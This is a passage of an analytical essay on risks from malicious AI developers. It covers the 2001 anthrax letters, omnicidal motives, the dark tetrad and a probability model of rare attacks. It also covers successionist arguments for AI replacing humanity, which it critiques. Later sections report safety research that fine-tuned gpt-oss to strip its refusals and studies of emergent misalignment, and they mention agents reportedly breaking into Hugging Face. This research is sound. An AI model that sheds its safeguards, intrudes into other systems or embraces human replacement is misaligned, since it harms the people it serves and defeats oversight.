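An AI developer already has the training, equipment and permission that Aum lacked, and in that respect is more like the person who mailed anthrax to American media offices and two US senators in autumn 2001. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people caught anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

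After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a US government microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters. As CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) recounts, Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing to file charges, so no court tested the evidence.

The FBI had traced the anthrax to a flask that Ivins was responsible for, and it asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the methods behind that finding. In 2011, their panel found that the FBI had identified the strain correctly, but that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. Good Morning America reported that the anthrax was "consistent with" the flask but had not come directly from it, because an intermediate growth step would have been needed, and that the data did not rule out other sources. The panel also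 disputed the claim that only Ivins had the skill to prepare the spores, according to KPBS (2011). The panel did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, which was outside its assignment.

If the FBI was right, one insider caused more harm with anthrax than a cult that had a billion dollars. He didn't need recruits, and he had passed whatever checks his employer made. But the case is weak evidence about the wish for mass death, because whoever sent the letters chose only a handful of addresses, which suggests they wanted to frighten the country more than to kill large numbers of people. After seven years of work on a physical sample, people could still dispute who made it. Investigators may find it even harder to prove who fine-tuned a copy of an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

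### Who would want everyone dead

The philosopher Émile Torres has asked who would press a button that killed everybody, if such a button existed. Torres calls these people omnicidal agents and describes several types:

- believers who think that the world must end before a better one can begin, as Aum's members came to think
- radical environmentalists who regard humanity as a disease of the planet
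- people who believe that nothing matters more than ending suffering, and who would end all life to achieve it
- lone killers with a grudge against the whole human race

Torres argues more generally that a catastrophe of this kind needs both an agent and a tool, and that researchers have studied dangerous tools much more than the people who might use them. Different types of agent would want different AI systems. An environmentalist who wants to save other species would have to reject a system that might destroy those species as well as humans, whereas someone who wants to end all suffering would want it to kill animals too.

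The imaginary button also makes omnicide too easy. Pressing it takes a second and no skill, so anyone who wanted everyone dead, even briefly, could do it. Training an AI system to kill everybody would take months or years of sustained work, during which a developer could recover from a depression, fall in love or be found out by a colleague. The number of people who would press the button is therefore an upper limit on the number who would build such a system, and probably much higher than the actual number.

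### Dictators and the dark tetrad

People who wanted everyone dead have killed very few. The largest deliberate killings were the work of rulers who wanted some people dead and the rest obedient. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the personalities of such rulers help to explain what they did. They concentrate on four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad:

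| Trait | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Deceiving and manipulating others for one's own ends, with no interest in morality |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration |
| Psychopathy | Boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt |
| Sadism | Pleasure in other people's pain |

Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, Mao enjoyed watching torture, and Hitler had films made of the deaths of men who had plotted against him. All three built cults around themselves. Althaus and Baumann infer that such people often reach power, partly because they want it more than others do and will betray a friend to get it. They believe that such a ruler could use advanced AI to make his rule permanent.

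People with dark traits also tend to take more risks, so Althaus and Baumann expect them to ignore warning signs and skip precautions when running an AI project, which could cause accidents.

Ideology and circumstances may matter more than personality, and Althaus and Baumann largely accept this. They grant that fanatical ideologies have probably had a much bigger effect on history, that unstable countries favour ruthless people, and that power corrupts. But they argue that personality matters too, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This is a fair point, but Khrushchev inherited a country that Stalin had already terrorised and a party that did not want to go through it again. A handful of leaders in such different situations can't show how much was due to character. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence that connects leaders like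 Stalin to wider dangers, such as wars between great powers, "fairly weak".

#### How common the traits are

Althaus and Baumann write that everyone has these traits to some degree and that mild forms are common, but they focus only on the extreme end. Psychologists often estimate that about 1% of adults are psychopaths, though the figure depends heavily on the test. That would be tens of millions of people worldwide. Almost none of them will ever attempt mass murder, so psychopathy alone is a very poor predictor of it.

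The rate among AI developers could be higher than 1%. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that people with dark traits may be over-represented among business, military and political leaders. But these studies provide little information about the people who matter most here, because psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, the violent and impulsive ones who got caught. A patient, charming person with the same lack of conscience has no reason to see a therapist and may never break the law.

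Diagnosis from a distance is even less reliable. Historians look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who killed millions than in one who built railways, so some of the link between dark traits and atrocities may come from this bias in biographies. Contemporaries are no more reliable. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. People also readily see evil in their opponents and overlook it on their own side. An outsider who decides from interviews and social media posts that the head of an AI company is a psychopath is mostly guessing. A better screening test for such traits would have to work on people who are trying to pass it.

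### A model of rare attempts

Even if malicious developers are very rare, one of them may eventually succeed if enough people have the means. A simple model shows how fast the danger grows. Let *N* be the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe, *T* the number of years, and *p* the chance that a given group tries and succeeds in a given year. One group gets through one year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. If every group and every year is independent of the others, all the groups get through all the years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

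*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

Over ten years, the model gives these results:

| Yearly chance per group (*p*) | 5 groups | 50 groups | 500 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

If each capable group has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year (*p*), a world with five such groups will probably go a decade without mass harm, and a world with 500 almost certainly will not. Multiplying the number of groups by 100 raises the risk about as much as multiplying *p* by 100.

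All of this depends on *p*, and history barely constrains it. In the years after Aum's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) found that this had still not happened about 25 years after Aum was active. The forecasts were wrong, but the record is still consistent with a *p* of 0.1%. If 50 groups had been capable throughout those 25 years, each with a yearly chance of 0.1%, there would have been a 29% chance of no catastrophe. Ruling out 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 group-years without a success (50 groups for 60 years, for example). Yet Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, could name only one group that had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological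 agents.

#### Are the attempts independent?

The model treats each year as independent, although a group that wants mass death this year will probably want it next year too. This simplification makes little difference. Suppose that 1 group in 100 is malicious, with a 10% chance of success each year, and that the other 99 would never try. The average annual chance per group is still 0.1%. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 3% with five groups and 96% with 500, close to the 5% and 99% in the simple model.

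It matters much more whether every group's success depends on the same fact, such as whether AI makes some terrible weapon feasible for everyone or the weapon can't work at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it works, giving each group a 1% yearly chance of using it successfully, and a 90% chance that nobody can ever succeed. Each group's average yearly chance is again 0.1%, but the ten-year risk from 500 groups is now about 10% instead of 99%, because there is a 90% chance that all of them fail. Much of the disagreement about malicious developers is about whether such a weapon, which Nielsen called a recipe for ruin, is possible.

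Groups can also influence each other. A spectacular attack may inspire imitators and raise *p* for everybody, while a failure like Aum's may discourage others.

#### Is *p* constant, and what about defence?

The first five groups able to build something are rarely typical of the next 500. At first only large companies and governments can do it, and they have employees, lawyers and much to lose. Later groups may be smaller and have no one overseeing them. If so, the average *p* rises with *N*, and the simple model underestimates the danger. The average could also fall if most of the newcomers are universities and hospitals. The risk depends on the sum of the individual chances, so one determined group with a chance of 5% a year adds as much risk as 50 groups with a chance of 0.1% each.

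The model also leaves out defenders. If they stop 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the ten-year risk from 500 groups falls from 99% to 39%. They have to stop 99% to bring it down to 5%, the risk that five groups would pose with no defence. LeCun's good AI would have to stop 99% of such attempts every year, against every method of attack.

#### The apocalyptic residual

The same reasoning underlies Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the starting point of Nielsen's argument. Bostrom adds that a cheap, catastrophic technology would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation unless the world left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can settle disputes between states, and people have a very wide range of motives. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would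 destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

He asks readers to imagine that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of cheap household materials. Most people would never make one, but cities would soon be destroyed. In the model, such a discovery raises *N* to billions, so even a tiny *p* is enough for this to happen. If one person in a million belonged to the residual, there would be about 8,000 such people.

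The bomb example is convincing because it removes every obstacle. If a real technology needed ten skilled people and a year of work, most people who want to cause a catastrophe couldn't use it, since they would have to find each other and cooperate without being noticed. In Bostrom's argument, the ease of causing a catastrophe matters more than the number of people who want one, because that number is probably never zero.

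### How fast the number of capable groups grows

The number of capable groups depends largely on how soon somebody publishes an open-weight model nearly as good as the leading systems. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about three months on average, on an index that combines many tests. A year earlier, it had estimated the gap at about a year, using a different method.

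Suppose five companies develop systems that could help cause a catastrophe, and 500 groups gain the same capability once an open-weight model catches up. With *p* at 0.1%, the ten-year risk is 99.2% if the open-weight model lags by three months and 98.9% if it lags by a year. The difference is tiny because both lags are short compared with a decade. To cut the risk to 50%, open-weight models would have to stay behind for almost nine years.

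On these assumptions, the lag is useful mainly as time to prepare. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own system can warn software makers, vaccine researchers or the police before everyone else has that ability. A year is enough to repair a lot of software, but it may be too short to build a vaccine factory. Nobody can take back the copies of a model after it becomes public.

The calculation probably exaggerates how fast *N* grows. An open-weight model that does as well on a general index may still be worse at what a malicious developer needs. Its publisher might leave dangerous material out of the training data, and the largest models need expensive computers to run. Above all, a model is only part of what a group needs. Aum had trucks, land and chemists but still couldn't make its biological weapons work.

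### Do competence and the wish to kill everyone coincide?

The best objection to the model is that *p* may be almost zero, because people able to build such a system are not the kind who want everyone dead. Acquiring the skill takes years of patience and cooperation, and people who succeed at it usually have friends, money and a future they look forward to. People who hate all of humanity tend to be isolated or in despair, and they have trouble running anything. On this view, Aum's bungling was to be expected, because a group that obeys a leader who expects the apocalypse will make other bad decisions too.

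Aum gives this objection some support, but it also shows how the aim and the skill can come together. Asahara supplied the aim and Tsuchiya the chemistry, and Tsuchiya reportedly joined for the laboratory. Skilled people can join an organisation before it turns violent, or work for it without knowing its purpose. One person therefore doesn't need to have both the aim and the skill, but the group does need a leader who can keep talented people loyal as his aims get worse. If AI systems could do the chemist's work, a leader like Asahara would no longer need to find a chemist and persuade him to stay.

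The objection also applies only to omnicide. Stalin and Mao wanted to rule, and millions died under their governments, which could organise railways and armies. History has many capable people who wanted power and would accept any number of deaths to get it, and such a person would have good reason to want an AI company that works well.

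## What AI developers and their staff say they want

Someone who ran an AI company and wanted power would be unlikely to say so. But people who build AI often discuss their aims in mission statements, interviews and open letters, and a few say openly that they would accept AI replacing humanity.

### What a mission statement can prove

In July 2026 OpenAI described its core mission as working out how to "ensure increasingly powerful AI benefits everyone", in a statement that Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also say their work is meant to benefit humanity. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the goal of understanding the universe, which doesn't specify who should benefit.

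A commitment to benefit "everyone" is stronger than a commitment to benefit "humanity". A plan that made most people rich and ruined one small country might benefit humanity on balance, but it would not benefit everyone. Neither word specifies who decides what counts as a benefit, and people who seize power usually claim to act for the public. A goal that names no beneficiary, such as understanding the universe, does not prove indifference, since many harmless astronomers share that goal.

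A statement is evidence of someone's aims only if people with other aims would be less likely to make it. As an invented example, suppose 20% of AI companies have self-serving leaders and the rest are well-meaning. If 90% of the self-serving companies and 95% of the well-meaning ones promise to benefit humanity, hearing the promise lowers the chance that a company is self-serving only from 20% to 19%.

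An admission can be much better evidence, because the speaker risks harm by making it. Suppose that 5% of developers would accept human extinction and a tenth of them say so, while one in 1,000 of the others says the same thing as a joke or to shock. There is then an 84% chance that a developer who says it means it. Silence is weak evidence, since it only lowers the chance that a developer holds the view from 5% to about 4.5%.

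The guess that one in 1,000 would make the remark for effect may be too low for Silicon Valley. Jasmine Sun, who studies AI builders much as an anthropologist would, told Qureshi that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, and that people win status by building something disruptive and advertising it provocatively. If the figure were one in 100, the chance that a speaker meant the remark would fall from 84% to 34%.

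In his best-known remark on the subject, made months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", as Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* recounts. Because he may have been joking, the remark is better evidence that he had thought about the danger than that he was indifferent to it. That matters in Critch and Russell's classification, because creators who foresee a serious harm and go ahead can't later call it a mistake.

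### Page, Sutton and the "worthy successor"

Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most powerful person reputed to be a successionist. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a news report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. According to Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. David A. Price drew on the book for a *Wall Street Journal* essay, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

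All of this comes from other people's accounts of Page's private conversation, and the disagreement apparently ended his friendship with Musk. These accounts are not a reliable guide to how Page would run an AI project.

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Obsolete quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot.

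Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. The comparison is a good argument against owning a mind that can suffer, but it gives people little reason to accept being killed by one, because loving parents are still allowed to defend themselves against a child who tries to kill them.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a small movement around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on building one, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity carries it for now, and that AI might carry it much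 further. The audience applauded loudly.

Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about what should happen to people. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, and said that only a select group would make it through the change. A researcher from one of the major AI companies was content for nobody to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from human writing. Other guests wanted humans to have longer lives and better brains, which need not involve replacing anyone.

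Vox reports that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and concludes that this is not a fringe view. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and spoke in favour of AI that remains a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told Carson that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that Faggella considers his own view rare.

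The article also counts as supporters some people who have done little more than show interest in effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to the "biological substrate". Altman once posted to him, "you cannot outaccelerate me". We can't infer from this boast about speed whether Altman wants people to survive.

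### The argument for replacing people

Successionists differ in detail, but most of them rely on something like this argument:

1. A mind matters because of what it can experience or achieve, and its material is irrelevant.
2. An AI could experience or achieve far more than any human being.
3. Preferring humans merely because they are human is a bias, much like preferring one's own race.
4. So if AI would make more of the future than people would, people should let it take over.

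Many people who want humanity to survive accept the first step, since it would be odd to deny that a kind and intelligent alien matters. Successionists borrow the third step from campaigners against cruelty to animals, who have long called it speciesism to ignore suffering because it isn't human. Successionists can therefore see themselves as continuing the moral progress that ended slavery, and see people who want to keep AI under control for ever as planning an atrocity.

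Successionists don't see themselves as malicious, because they want as much happiness or wisdom in the universe as possible and regard human extinction as an acceptable loss, or as no loss at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, although their position would still allow a digital species to replace humanity as we know it.

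Expecting AI to replace us is different from being unwilling to resist if it does, hoping that it will, or working to bring it about. Sutton's published remarks express the first two attitudes. Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successor. A successionist can welcome the first and work hard to prevent the second. They can also sincerely promise to protect the future of "humanity" if they count our machines as part of it, so a mission statement containing this promise doesn't show whether its writers want our species to survive.

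### What the argument leaves out

The second step of the argument is about what an AI *could* be like, while the fourth is about the AI that will actually take over. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with two stories. In one, machines with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, make art and remember us fondly. In the other, a machine with no inner life kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Both involve something more intelligent than people, but only the first contains anything successionists claim to value.

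It is also uncertain whether AI systems will be conscious or separate individuals, and whether they will care about music or philosophy when these do nothing for their goals. Ruthless optimisation might remove all such interests. People also can't count on merging with the machines. In chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone for about ten years after a computer beat the champion Garry Kasparov, but today the human adds nothing.

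A successionist can reply that a small chance of an enormous good is worth taking. If the whole human future is worth 1 and a flourishing AI future is worth 1,000, then even a 1% chance that the AIs would be conscious gives handing over the world an expected value of 10, ten times the value of keeping it. So doubts about consciousness aren't enough to defeat the argument, at least for somebody who simply adds up value.

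But by the same arithmetic, that person has two reasons not to replace anyone yet. One is that humans and AI can usually both exist, which makes the total 1,001. A successionist may object that AI could make better use of whatever people consume, but people need only one planet, and an AI civilisation that spread through a galaxy would lose very little by leaving it to them.

The other reason is that people could wait until they know more. Suppose handing over the world to superintelligent systems that feel is worth 1,000, and handing it to systems that feel nothing is worth zero. If there is a 50% chance that the first such systems feel nothing, handing over the world to them is worth 500. If people wait, learn how to tell the difference, and then build the kind that feels, the handover is worth nearly 1,000. Rushing would make sense only if the delay destroyed at least half of that value.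 This assumes that people can find out which systems feel, which some philosophers doubt. Still, it is a serious problem for Verdon's wish to go as fast as possible. Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with the decision.

The last objection rests on rights, not on adding up value. Astral Codex Ten bets that even Page would fight for the humans if a fleet of conscious, cultured and far more advanced aliens came to kill us and take the Earth. Calling this prejudice would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and a being that kills them for their planet is less admirable than it thinks.

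The alien fleet example is too simple because it involves force, and humanity could be replaced without it. If people gradually chose to have fewer children and left more of the world to machines they admired, nobody's right to life would be violated. *Should The Future Be Human?* accepts this, and is most open to replacement without force. The objection therefore defeats the researcher who is content for everyone to die, but not a successionist who would ask permission and accept a refusal.

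The reporter who attended Faggella's symposium gives a different reply in Vox, arguing that value is always value to somebody and that human beings are valuable to themselves. That is a fair answer to people who claim to judge from the viewpoint of the cosmos, but the same argument could apply to an AI with interests. She also concedes that defenders of humanity need a better idea of what they are defending, because people have always changed, as when the farming diet reshaped our jaws.

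### Does the belief spread because it is comforting?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why successionism spreads, rather than whether it is true. It is painful to believe that your work might kill everyone. Someone who believes this could change jobs, or could adopt a story in which replacing humanity is desirable, heroic or at least inevitable. Kulveit expects such stories to emerge and spread through cultural evolution because they relieve the discomfort.

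Kulveit's explanation is plausible but easy to misuse. One reader objected that the opposite belief can be explained in a similar way, since the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they know a very important secret. An explanation that works equally well for both sides can't show which is mistaken. Kulveit answered that metaethics is hard enough for people to find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything, and that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, though this last claim is his impression and not a count. His explanation is most useful as a warning to developers, who have an unusually strong motive to find the argument for successionism convincing and should check it more carefully than other people.

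### How many developers would accept it?

The most often repeated figure comes from Andrew Critch, co-author of *TASRA*. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

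Critch presents his estimate as a personal one. People may have been franker with a colleague than they would be with a pollster, which counts in its favour. But his acquaintances are not a random sample, and because he is known for worrying about extinction, he probably has more conversations about it than most people do. Being "okay with" extinction could also mean anything from casual indifference to a plan to bring it about. If he spoke to 300 people, his range corresponds to between 3 and 30 of them.

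Critch also puts the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 at about 85%. He attributes 35 percentage points of this to losing control of an early AGI, and the other 50 to industries that no longer need people gradually taking over the economy, which he blames on successionism. It would be enough, without any plot, for some developers to want this and for others not to mind. One reader of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so the difficulty will be getting them to agree that it is coming.

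Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about other things:

| Survey | What it asked | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) | How likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Whether that would be acceptable |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% of 111 experts agreed) | What they count as a catastrophe |
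| RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* | What worries researchers most (3% named a threat to human existence) | Whether the rest are unworried because they think it unlikely or because they don't mind |

A researcher's forecast doesn't show what the researcher wants. One who expects extinction may be working to prevent it, and one who would welcome an AI successor to humanity may think none will arrive this century. Researchers' answers about risk are also more mixed than headlines suggest. In the survey of 111 experts, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. AI safety researchers firmly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the other two groups averaged 3.27 and 3.57.

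Even a survey that asked directly could mismeasure a rare opinion. If exactly 1% of researchers accepted replacement, a random sample of 111 would have a 33% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would be less likely to miss them, but some respondents tick boxes carelessly. If 10 of 1,000 respondents sincerely accepted replacement and another 10 chose that answer carelessly, the survey would show 2% instead of 1%. The wording would also matter, since many more people would say yes to "Would you accept a future without humans if nobody had been forced?" than to "Would you let an AI kill your family?"

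The share of researchers who are successionists matters less than which researchers they are. Ten who run training at a large laboratory matter more than a thousand who write about succession online. Sun points out that very few people have the technical ability to build the leading systems, so their personal beliefs could shape decisions that affect everyone.

### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at the leading companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In his commentary on the letter, Zvi argues that steering AI will require cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and that it will be too late unless somebody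 lays the groundwork in advance.

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatories. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200, including senior executives, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

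Many people who build AI evidently think that their industry may need a way to slow down and can't create one alone. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies consist of people who don't care what happens. However, people chose whether to sign the letter, so the signatures aren't evidence of what the rest of the staff believe, and a successionist could sign in the hope of getting a better successor. On the first day, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may dislike publicity, but this suggests that making even a mild request can feel risky to an employee.

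OpenAI replied that the world will need to pace AI at some point if progress becomes fast enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

### Good aims in a race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies that say this sort of thing keep going: no laboratory can afford to brake alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other side does, although both would do better if they cooperated. With invented scores, the outcomes for one company might be:

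| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **The company races** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival slows down, a company scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, the company scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So both companies race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by slowing down.

These scores suit a self-serving company, which enjoys winning even if the race endangers everyone. A company that cared about everyone would be less pleased to win such a race, so its score for racing against a slow rival might be 2. It would then prefer to slow down if it expected the rival to do so too. Let *t* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 3*t* on average, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*. Slowing down is better only if *t* is more than one half, so a well-meaning company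 that thinks the chance is lower will race, just as a self-serving one would.

An outsider who sees a company racing its rivals therefore can't conclude that its mission statement is a lie. The statement is also a poor guide to what the company will do, because that depends as much on its opinion of its rivals as on its own aims. If companies could check that their rivals had slowed down, a well-meaning company would slow down too, while a self-serving one would look for a way to cheat.

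Until companies can check what developers say they want, the best evidence of a developer's aims is what it gives up for them. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI gave up more by pausing than by saying it wants to benefit everyone, so the pause is better evidence of concern. But a self-serving company would also have had reason to stop while its agents were attacking other businesses.

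Military work shows pressure in the other direction. After Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. Hundreds of employees of the two companies signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and wrote that this tactic works only if none of them knows where the others stand. In the terms of the calculation, they were trying to raise *t*, which staff can do by telling each other what they would refuse to build. Executives still decide whether to sign the contract.

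## Experiments in which researchers built harmful models on purpose

Developers' statements and sacrifices give some evidence of their aims, but they don't show what somebody with bad aims could do. To study that, some safety researchers try to train a harmful model in a controlled setting and measure how well they succeed, or they hide an aim in a model and ask other people to find it.

The question is urgent for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Before publishing a model, its developer therefore needs to know how harmful the most malicious user could make it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment has to cover malicious fine-tuning, but how to estimate the worst case rigorously remains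 unclear.

### OpenAI's hostile version of its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger version of its open-weight model gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers played an attacker who had technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and then to become as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking.

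Retraining easily cut the refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, so testing it alone would not have shown what the model knew. The retrained version scored higher than human experts, who get about 20%.

Raising the model's abilities was harder:

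| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a closed OpenAI model | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No comparison |

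Every model scored 0% without hints in the hardest hacking tests, which simulated whole computer networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which extra practice at hacking did little to fix.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that even the retrained model fell short of "High" in both biology and hacking. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

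The attack was a demanding test because it used OpenAI's best training methods. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and some weaknesses in the study could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data, gave the model simple tools, and didn't put back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. However, they also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, so those models may be more dangerous than they appeared, and gpt-oss may add less to the existing danger than the study suggested.

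Comparing each new model with existing ones also has a drawback that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A series of releases can greatly increase the danger even if each release increases it only slightly. If ten models in a row are each 5% more capable than the one before, the tenth is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first.

The results also go out of date quickly. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent April 2026 evaluation of another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. The evaluators found that its abilities in areas useful for both good and harm were similar to those of two leading closed models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that it refused far fewer weapons-related requests than they did. If this second-hand account is accurate, an attacker in 2026 could start with a much stronger model than the one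 OpenAI tested.

### Narrow bad training, broad hostility

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it a hostile aim, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can accidentally produce something resembling one. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

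In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they trained one copy of GPT-4o on correct answers, another on obviously wrong answers and a third on subtly wrong ones. They asked every copy 44 questions unrelated to its training and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

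In every field tested, training the model on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. This rules out the simplest explanation, that any further training weakens a model's good behaviour. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it can't just be a loss of learned refusals. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd advice.

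*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that other researchers have since reproduced the effect in several model families and with different training methods. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that some questions bring out much more misalignment than others.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into features that people can often interpret. A feature they call a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Increasing it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned copies behave better. They suggest that bad training may draw on an idea of a malicious character that the model already has. They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives a model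 only a score for each answer and no bad answers to copy. This fits their explanation, because scores alone contain too little information to describe a whole personality.

Emergent misalignment gives some support to the theoretical argument that bad goals are easier to instil than good ones, because the researchers produced hostile answers without specifying a hostile goal. But the 44 questions measure only what a model says. A model that tells someone to rob a bank may not plan a robbery itself or pursue a cruel aim consistently for months.

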